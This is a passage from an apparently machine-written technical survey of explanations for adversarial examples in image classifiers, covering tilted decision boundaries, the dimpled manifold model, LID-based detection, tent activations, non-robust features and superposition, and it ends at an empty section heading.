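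Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial inputs by a tilted decision boundary, without assuming pockets. Suppose that inputs have two coordinates and that $x_2 = 0$ for every natural input. The classifiers $f = x_1$ and $f = x_1 + 10x_2$ then agree on all natural inputs. The point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the first classifier's boundary but only about 0.1 from the second's, and the shortest path to the second is almost entirely in the $x_2$ direction. The second boundary is tilted by 84 degrees relative to the first, and no test on natural data would reveal the tilt.

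If natural inputs vary slightly in the second direction, tilting the boundary changes a few predictions. For normally distributed data with variance $v$ along the main direction and $v_z$ along the other, tilting from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the class of a share

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{v_z/v}\,\tan\theta_2\Big) - \arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{v_z/v}\,\tan\theta_1\Big)\right]$$

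of the inputs. With $v = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2 per cent of inputs, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input. In experiments with linear support vector machines, weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights) let the boundary tilt in this way to fit the training data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

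Boundary tilting can occur with a flat boundary, but Tanay and Griffin argue that linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. They built two classes of images. The left half of every image was noisy, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image to the classifier's boundary turns the right half grey, and a person would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

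Tanay and Griffin also dispute that more input coordinates make a linear classifier more vulnerable. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as strong as before. The linear account assumes that an image's contributions to a weighted sum mostly cancel. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other, so the image's contribution grows as fast as the perturbation's. On their account, extra coordinates matter when they add directions in which natural images hardly vary.

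Their analysis covers only linear classifiers. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a similar picture for neural networks. They represent natural images as a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with red and blue clusters of training points on it. They argue that training makes the decision boundary a second sheet that lies almost flat against the first, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than the vertical wall one might expect between the colours.

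In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the data manifold, which they call clinging, and then slowly forms the dimples. The network also develops steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold, because these let it classify the training points confidently with shallow dimples. An attack then only has to move an image a short distance perpendicular to the manifold to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it hardly moves the image towards natural images of the other class.

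### Objections to the dimpled manifold model

The two phases are visible in networks with two or three inputs. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But this distance was already small before training, as one would also expect from the theorems about random networks.

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to $k$ numbers and reconstructs it. Changing each number slightly gives one direction along the manifold, for $k$ directions in total. They split $L_2$ PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and also ran attacks restricted to either the along-manifold or the perpendicular directions. In the table, the length ratio is a perturbation's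 length divided by the length of its part along the manifold, so a higher ratio means the perturbation is more perpendicular to the manifold. The last two columns give the perturbation length each restricted attack needed, as a multiple of the length for unrestricted PGD.

| Dataset | Length ratio, random vector | Length ratio, PGD | Attack along the manifold | Attack perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
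| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

Attacks along the manifold needed perturbations about four to six times as long. This seems to support the model, but a random vector in $n$ dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to a $k$-dimensional surface, with a length ratio of about $\sqrt{n/k}$. The PGD perturbations were less perpendicular than random vectors on MNIST and ImageNet, and only slightly more perpendicular on CIFAR-10.

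The longer distances along the manifold add little to this evidence. If a classifier is affine around an image and the unrestricted attack follows its gradient, an attack confined to the manifold needs a perturbation exactly the length ratio times as long. The third and fourth columns nearly agree, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would produce similar results without any clinging or dimples.

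The approximation of the manifold is also coarse compared with the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, while the unrestricted perturbations had a length of about 0.30. Their reported squared error implies a smaller reconstruction distance of roughly 0.55. By either figure, the clean images were already further from the approximated manifold than the attack moved them.

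Shamir and colleagues name transfer, where adversarial inputs made for one network often fool others, as the main open problem. If training leaves a network's behaviour away from the data unconstrained, two networks should behave differently there. Consistent with this, *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes failed transfer to parts of the perturbation that leave the manifold and exploit peculiarities of the network used to make it. Successful transfer then needs another explanation, such as features that different networks share.

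"Unconstrained" may also be too strong a word. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites a theorem by Anders and colleagues that a function can be zero everywhere on a smooth manifold and still have almost any chosen gradient perpendicular to it. So correct outputs on the data alone can't determine the perpendicular gradient. But in the paper's experiments, the perpendicular part of trained networks' Jacobians was highly informative. The paper suggests that the network's limited capacity, the optimisation process and regularisation all constrain that part.

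Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a different geometric explanation, based on the size of the region a network confidently assigns to each class. Starting from images of random noise, they followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90 per cent. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class by the same measure. They infer that each class's region fills most of the input space and therefore passes close to every image. But the starting noise already varied in all 3,072 dimensions, so small changes to it would leave the measured dimension high. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of 18 networks, in which those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust.

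### A theorem for networks trained on a flat subspace

In the example with $f = x_1 + 10x_2$, gradient descent would never correct the weight of 10. Every training input has $x_2 = 0$, so the loss doesn't depend on that weight. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, base a theorem on this observation. It covers ReLU networks, unlike the theorem in the later MALT paper, which needs a smooth activation function. The network is

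$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each outgoing weight $u_i$ is fixed at $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. Each $w_i$ starts as a Gaussian random vector of length about 1, and gradient descent trains it. The inputs have $d$ coordinates, but all the training inputs lie in a subspace $P$ of dimension $d-\ell$, which leaves $\ell$ dimensions perpendicular to $P$.

As in the MALT paper's theorem, the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, keeps its random starting value, with a length of about $\sqrt{\ell/d}$. At an input $x_0$ in $P$ that turns on $k$ units, the perpendicular part of the gradient is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over those units. This is a sum of $k$ random vectors, each of length about $\sqrt{\ell/(md)}$, so its length is about $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, it is no shorter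 than

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, 216 directions capture 95 per cent of the variance. If images lay exactly in those directions and half the units were on, the bound would be 0.48, for inputs with typical length $\sqrt d \approx 55$. Real images also vary a little in the other 2,856 directions, so training can change the weights there, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee a nearby adversarial input, because the gradient could shrink as units switch. A second theorem therefore constructs the perturbation. If the output at $x_0$ is positive, it is a positive multiple of

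$$\sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i \;-\; \sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i.$$

With high probability, this raises the sum at every unit with a negative outgoing weight and doesn't raise it at any unit with a positive one. Neither change can increase the output. Units with positive outgoing weights may turn off and units with negative ones may turn on, but these region crossings can only lower the output, so the proof doesn't need the network to be nearly linear along the path. If the output is negative, the opposite perturbation works, so every input in $P$ can be attacked along the same line.

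The perturbation $z$ has length

$$\lVert z\rVert \le 8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units whose outgoing weight has the opposite sign to the output. If $k'/m$ and $\ell/d$ stay fixed, this bound depends only on the size of the output, while the typical length of an input grows as $\sqrt d$. For large enough $d$, the perturbation is therefore relatively small.

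The guarantee is weak at the size of CIFAR-10. With an output of 1 and $k' = m/4$, the bound is 47, close to the input's length of 55. The theorem also requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden units when $\ell = 2{,}856$. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique.

They prove that two changes to training reduce the perpendicular gradient. One is to start with smaller weights. If each initial weight has standard deviation $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, the perpendicular gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. With $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt2)$, the bound is no more than $1/\sqrt d$. At that gradient, a perpendicular perturbation would have to be about as long as the input to change the output by 1.

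The other change is $L_2$ regularisation, which multiplies $\hat w_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every training step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the penalty strength. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, reaching the same bound for CIFAR-10-sized inputs takes about 87,000 steps. Both proofs limit the gradient only at points in $P$ and don't guarantee robustness to perturbations within $P$. In an experiment with a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights made unrestricted and perpendicular attacks harder but had little effect on attacks within the subspace. Whether the theorem extends to curved manifolds is an open problem.

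### Unusual inputs and unusual activations

These explanations are about inputs, but researchers often test a different claim, that adversarial inputs produce activations which are rare among clean inputs. Neither claim implies the other. The tilted classifier can be written as a ReLU network:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 10x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 10x_2), \qquad f = h_1 - h_2.$$

An attack that moves (1, 0) to (1, −0.2) takes the input off the line on which all natural inputs lie, but the resulting activations are ordinary for the other class. The activations change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which are exactly the activations of the natural input (−1, 0).

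An adversarial input can also produce rare activations without leaving the manifold. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, and activations there are rare if few natural inputs lie near it. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, draws a related distinction between how close points on the manifold are to the boundary and how a particular attack travels through the surrounding space to reach it.

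The manifold account therefore predicts unusual activations only if later layers preserve what is unnatural about the input. If they do, adversarial activations should lie where clean activations are sparse. Random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation is a useful comparison because it is also almost entirely perpendicular to the manifold but rarely changes the predicted class.

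### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested the prediction by estimating how many dimensions the data seem to have around a point. In an $m$-dimensional region with evenly spread points, the number of points within distance $r$ grows as $r^m$. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates $m$ from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean activations:

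$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

With two neighbours at distances 0.5 and 1, the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 2.9. If the first neighbour is at distance 0.9 instead, the estimate rises to 19. A point away from the manifold tends to have neighbours at similar distances, so its LID should be high. As with cosine distance, rescaling a whole layer does not change the estimate, but rescaling single units can.

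Ma and colleagues computed LID at every layer, using batches of 100 clean images and 20 or 30 neighbours, and trained a logistic regression on the results to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones. They used five attacks: a single gradient step; a repeated version that stops at the first misclassification; a repeated version that always takes 50 steps; JSMA, which changes a few selected pixels; and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean or noisy one. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

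| Dataset | Single step | Repeated, stops early | Repeated, 50 steps | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.89 | 99.60 | 99.83 | 92.24 | 99.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 95.87 | 98.94 |
| SVHN | 97.61 | 87.55 | 99.72 | 95.07 | 97.60 |

On CIFAR-10, the noisy images had almost the same LID at the output layer as the clean ones, even though the noise was as large as the adversarial perturbations. By this measure, the noise moved images off the manifold without producing unusual activations.

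Ma and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs occupy a higher-dimensional region because an attack can change every pixel. In their CIFAR-10 measurements, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) distinguished Carlini–Wagner images from the rest only in the fully connected layers and later, and did so best at the output. In the input and the convolutional layers, it was no better than guessing. These results support a difference in late activations but not in input space.

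Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, showed that the late difference is less general than it looks. They raised the Carlini–Wagner constant $\kappa$, which makes the wrong class win by a larger margin, and retrained the detector on the same attack at the same $\kappa$. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89 per cent of adversarial images at $\kappa = 0$ but only 43 per cent at $\kappa = 20$. When they trained it on several values of $\kappa$ at once, it caught less than 45 per cent at every value. Against EAD, a related attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, it caught between 43 and 65 per cent even at $\kappa = 0$, depending on how EAD chose its final image.

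High-confidence attacks may place an image's activations among those of the wrong class, where the neighbourhood looks ordinary. That can't be the full explanation, because the 50-step attack probably also moves images far past the decision boundary, yet LID detected it almost perfectly.

Lu and colleagues also tested the detector on adversarial images made for a different network. On CIFAR-10 at $\kappa = 0$, it flagged only 1 per cent of transferred Carlini–Wagner images, but the target network still classified 96 per cent of them correctly, so few of the attacks had succeeded. The MNIST test at $\kappa = 40$ was fairer, because transferred EAD images fooled the target network about 98 per cent of the time. The detector flagged only 31 per cent of these images.

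An attack can also cause errors while keeping activations close to those of clean inputs, as FGSM did in the small MNIST networks of Ismalej and colleagues.

### Open space and tent activations

Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, blame the ReLU itself. They use "open space" for the region far from any training example. A ReLU's output grows without limit as its sum increases, so a unit can respond strongly to sums much larger than any it received in training. They replaced it with a tent,

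$$\max(0,\ \delta - |z|),$$

which is zero whenever the sum $z$ is further than $\delta$ from zero. Training adjusts $\delta$, with a penalty that keeps the tents narrow.

In an MNIST network with ReLUs, PGD shifted the sums entering the top two activation layers towards larger absolute values. The shift was smaller in a network with tent activations. This fits the prediction that adversarial inputs produce unusual activations, but PGD raises the loss as much as it can within its limit, here a change of 0.3 per pixel, and could enlarge the sums just by making the network more confident in the wrong class.

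Rozsa and Boult also prove that ReLUs have unlimited open space risk, a measure of how strongly a unit responds far from the training data. That result concerns arbitrarily large sums, whereas an adversarial input is close to a clean one. They argue that adversarial inputs are still in open space because these inputs are far from the training examples of the class the network assigns them. But an ordinary misclassified test image is equally far from the examples of its assigned class, so this distance doesn't show that the attack moved the input out of the region of natural data.

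Networks with tents seemed very robust. On CIFAR-10, the larger network averaged 73.5 per cent accuracy over six attacks, against 41.8 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Other results suggest that the tents mainly deprived the attacks of useful gradients, since a tent has zero slope outside its range. On MNIST, the best tent network classified 87.56 per cent of FGSM images correctly when the attack used that network's gradients, but only 73.90 per cent when the images were generated using an ordinary ReLU network. An attack with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without access, so the direct attacks had failed to find adversarial inputs within the budget.

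## The account from features and their overlap

Accounts based on the data manifold don't easily explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks transfer because perturbations carry information about the class. In their view, natural images contain patterns that predict the class, but people don't notice these patterns and small perturbations can reverse them. A classifier trained for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, so separately trained networks rely on many of the same ones.

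They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number, shifted so that its average over the data is zero. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to match the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

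A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a deep network's last hidden layer as the features it uses, so an attack on a non-robust feature should appear directly in the displacement of those activations.

### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether perturbations carry useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training image until an ordinarily trained network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the perturbed image with that class. To a person, the resulting images look like mislabelled photographs. The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unperturbed, correctly labelled images.

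| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked, random wrong class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked, wrong class set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed rule gives the stricter test because, if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will get real dogs wrong. The network scored 43.7 per cent on real images, where guessing would give 10, so it must have learned from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial inputs most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

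The random-label version is weaker evidence, because an attack towards a random class can also add a small amount of that class's robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.5 per cent after training on the random-label images, but only 6.81 per cent after training on the fixed-rule images, which is worse than guessing.

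*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) shows that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. Wallace briefly trained a ResNet-18, kept the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these unmodified images reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the test set. On this reading, the labels carry information that the first network learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that this information consists of useful features. If the first network labels a horse on green grass as a frog, the second can learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

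A new network learns almost nothing from some adversarial inputs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that fools one CIFAR-10 network while ten others still classify the image correctly. It succeeded on 98.6 per cent of images but transferred to a newly trained network on only 0.8 per cent, whereas PGD transferred on 52.1 per cent. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment, training on these images gave 2.5 per cent accuracy on the original test set, against 23.7 per cent with PGD. This result also counts against the idea that labels consistent with the first network are enough to recover what it learned. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such inputs exist and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial inputs to useful features.

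In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised the main later challenge, which concerns what counts as a "useful" feature. They built training sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that don't use labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the resulting activations, as a fraction of its accuracy after training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial inputs transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

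Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. This narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it, because a pattern can predict the label reliably even if learning it doesn't help a network fill in patches. The result does show that a pattern's presence in the data isn't enough to make every network use it.

### Superposition and interference

The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't specify how a network stores it. Interpretability research often treats a feature as a direction in activation space. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, the layer's activations are approximately $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. It can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually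 does little harm when only a few features are active at once.

The next layer can read out a feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. For directions of length 1, this gives

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the other features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with three features in two dimensions:

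$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0, 1), \qquad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1).$$

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by comparing the read-outs of the first two features. If $a = (0.8, 1, 0)$, the read-outs are 0.8 and 1, so it picks class 2. An attack then raises $a_3$ to 0.15 and leaves the other two features unchanged. The first read-out becomes $0.8 + 0.15\times0.71 \approx 0.91$ and the second becomes $1 - 0.15\times0.71 \approx 0.89$. The classifier now picks class 1, although feature 2 is still stronger than feature 1. The displacement, $0.15\,v_3 \approx (0.11, -0.11)$, is entirely along the direction of feature 3, which should not affect the decision.

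If $v_3$ were $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1)$ instead, raising $a_3$ would raise both read-outs equally and couldn't reverse their order. Both cases have the same number of features and dimensions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, $a_3$ would not affect the other read-outs.

On natural inputs, a negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove small amounts of interference, but an attack can activate many features that all interfere in the same direction. If 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's read-out by 0.5. This is the argument from linearity applied to features rather than pixels.

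### Changing the overlap in toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the idea that interference could make networks vulnerable, and found that vulnerability in small networks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, developed this into a general account of adversarial examples. Their toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them:

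$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. A column has a length of about 1 if the network represents that feature and about 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of all squared weights divided by 20 gives the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features had more superposition, and attacks with a tenth of the average input length increased their reconstruction error more. However, vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. In such a pair, one feature's interference with the other is negative, so the ReLU removes it.

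Making features rarer also changes the data on which the attack runs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their claim, because an attack has less to exploit when fewer ReLUs are active. They also changed robustness directly through adversarial training on data with the same sparsity, which reduced the number of features per dimension. They compared one robust and one non-robust network in detail, and the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the non-robust one. Adversarial inputs activated many overlapping features in the non-robust network but only a few in the robust one.

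In this toy setting, however, the inputs are the features, so an attack that changes many input coordinates activates many features by construction. An attack on an image changes pixels, and whether this activates many overlapping features inside the network has to be measured.

### From correlated inputs to transferable attacks

Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier that receives evidence for $k$ classes, compresses it linearly into $m$ hidden units, and has to pick the class with the most evidence. The true answer is known for every input, so they could count an attack as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the true answer. With as many hidden units as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent for two classes to 11.1 per cent for eight.

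They also derived the best $L_2$ perturbation for moving an input from class $s$ to class $t$:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s),$$

where $W_e$ contains the weights into the hidden layer and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the two classes' output weights. PGD perturbations matched this direction closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. But the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, and it holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes a similar objection: the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. The networks without compression are better evidence.

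The toy classifier may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the features overlap by the same amounts in both networks, and the best perturbation is the same. Stevinson and colleagues varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together, trained ten networks on each kind of data, and compared the networks in pairs.

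| Evidence for the classes | Similarity of feature arrangements (6 classes, 2 units) | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes on a ring tend to occur together | 0.92 | 98% |

The proposed explanation for why attacks transfer between networks when features are correlated is that training tends to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other. Strong correlations leave few ways to do that, so different networks end up arranging their features similarly. When features occur independently, many arrangements work equally well, and an attack that exploits the overlaps in one network usually fails on another.

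They looked for the same mechanism in image classifiers by inserting a narrow linear layer before the output. For each successful attack, they took every class other than the original and the target, and compared the perturbation's effect on that class's logit, estimated from the gradient, with the overlap between that class's output weights and $w_t - w_s$. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.80 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.33 with ten. In a vision transformer, it fell from 0.89 to 0.16.

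This pattern is partly due to the small number of dimensions. The first number is approximately the overlap between the class's output weights and the displacement. In a plane, a displacement that favours the target over the original class tends to point roughly along $w_t - w_s$, so the correlation tends to be high.

The vision transformer's accuracy under attack is harder to reconcile with the idea that superposition among the classes is the main cause of vulnerability. Widening the narrow layer from two units to ten removed most of the overlap and raised clean accuracy from 57.6 to 89.1 per cent, but accuracy under PGD at 2/255 rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues take this small gain as evidence that lack of capacity isn't the cause. It equally suggests that overlap at the output isn't the main cause in this network, although features in earlier layers could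 still interfere. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

### Counting active features in ResNet-18

If superposition is an important cause, the attack should move activations largely along directions that the network already uses for other features and that overlap with the features the attack needs to change. Adversarial inputs should also activate more features than clean ones, in combinations that natural images rarely produce. Random noise of the same length should lack this coordination. Some region crossings should matter too, because interference must overcome a unit's negative bias to turn it on.

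Testing this in a trained network requires a list of its features, which researchers try to obtain with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network with a hidden layer several times wider than the layer under study, trained to reconstruct that layer's activations with only a few hidden units active at a time. Each hidden unit has a direction in the original activation space, which researchers treat as a candidate feature.

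Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-18 for ImageNet and counted how many autoencoder units were active for 100,000 images in each condition.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM ÷ clean | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| Layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
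| Layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

The PGD column fits the prediction well. Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD, which takes many steps, exploits interference that builds up from layer to layer. By contrast, FGSM images activate about 1.3 times as many features as clean images early in the network, but this excess has mostly gone by layer 2 and is about 2 per cent at layer 4. Gorton and Lewis describe the early increase as lasting through layer 3, which the counts don't support.

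The number of active features can also stay nearly the same when different features become active. If FGSM turned off 60 features at layer 4 and turned on 62 others, the count would rise by only two, although half of the active features would be new. The PGD count may be large partly because of how far PGD moves images past the decision boundary, a difference between attacks that doesn't depend on superposition. The comparison also doesn't include images with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of each increase is specific to attacks.

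### How far to trust a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from clean activations. If an attack shifts the activations in a way not seen in training, the autoencoder must still reconstruct them from those directions, and it may need many weakly active units to approximate that one shift. The count of active units would then rise because the autoencoder fits the shifted activations poorly, even if the network itself had activated few additional features.

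The size of the activations can also affect how many autoencoder units turn on. Gorton and Lewis trained two kinds of autoencoder. One allows a fixed number of active units, so the varying counts presumably come from the other, whose units turn on when their sums exceed a threshold. If PGD simply made the layer-4 activations larger, more of these units would tend to turn on.

Stevinson and colleagues ran a check on a different network, a CLIP vision transformer that matches images with text. They selected images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. They then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network from there.

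| Layer replaced | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 2 |
| 5 | 99 | 1 |
| 8 | 99 | 1 |
| 11 | 86 | 11 |

The attack nearly always still works after reconstruction, so the autoencoder captures enough of the displacement to cause the wrong prediction. At layer 11, the autoencoder loses part of the attack, but also part of what the network needs for clean images. The check doesn't show that the active units correspond to features the network uses, since a sum of badly chosen directions could reproduce the same displacement. It also doesn't validate the autoencoders for ResNet-18.

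Gorton and Lewis also use reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition. Autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of an ordinary one, and Gorton and Lewis attribute this to less superposition. They say they have no other explanation for the lower error, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise warns that untested confounds limit what this measure can show about feature counts and interference.

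Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use autoencoders differently. They work out each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation across many inputs and define the effective number of features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$, but if one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, $F$ is about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives a measure of superposition. By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increases superposition while making a network more robust, which contradicts the simplest version of the account. But the measure depends on the same kind of autoencoder, so the contradiction could come from the measures as much as from the networks.

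### Whether overlap explains non-robust features

Non-robust features and superposition can both be real, because the first idea is about patterns in the data and the second is about how networks store what they learn. For example, a faint texture might predict "cat" in the training images, and a network might store it along a direction that overlaps with many others. Stevinson and colleagues go further and propose that a feature's robustness depends on how it is stored. The same feature could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

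Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. The new network's features probably have to overlap in much the same way as the first network's, or it could learn little from these combinations. Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks could then exploit overlaps peculiar to one network, and the poor transfer between training methods could reflect differences in how features overlap. This would explain all three results, but neither Nakkiran nor Li and colleagues measured the overlap.

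Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two views in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden units. He made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and labelled the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels he tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features.

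The design makes this result hard to avoid. A weak feature has a value of at most 0.2, but the attack's budget is a tenth of the average input length, which depends mostly on the strong features. When each feature is present a tenth of the time, the budget is about 0.95, almost five times a weak feature's largest value. So the attack can overwhelm any weak feature, and dropping such a feature adds little to the reconstruction error. The toy network also has no classes to predict, so its weak features don't meet the original definition of non-robust features, which requires them to predict a label.

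A model can be vulnerable to small perturbations without superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to fool linear MNIST classifiers, which had no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

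## In which layers and in how many directions the difference grows

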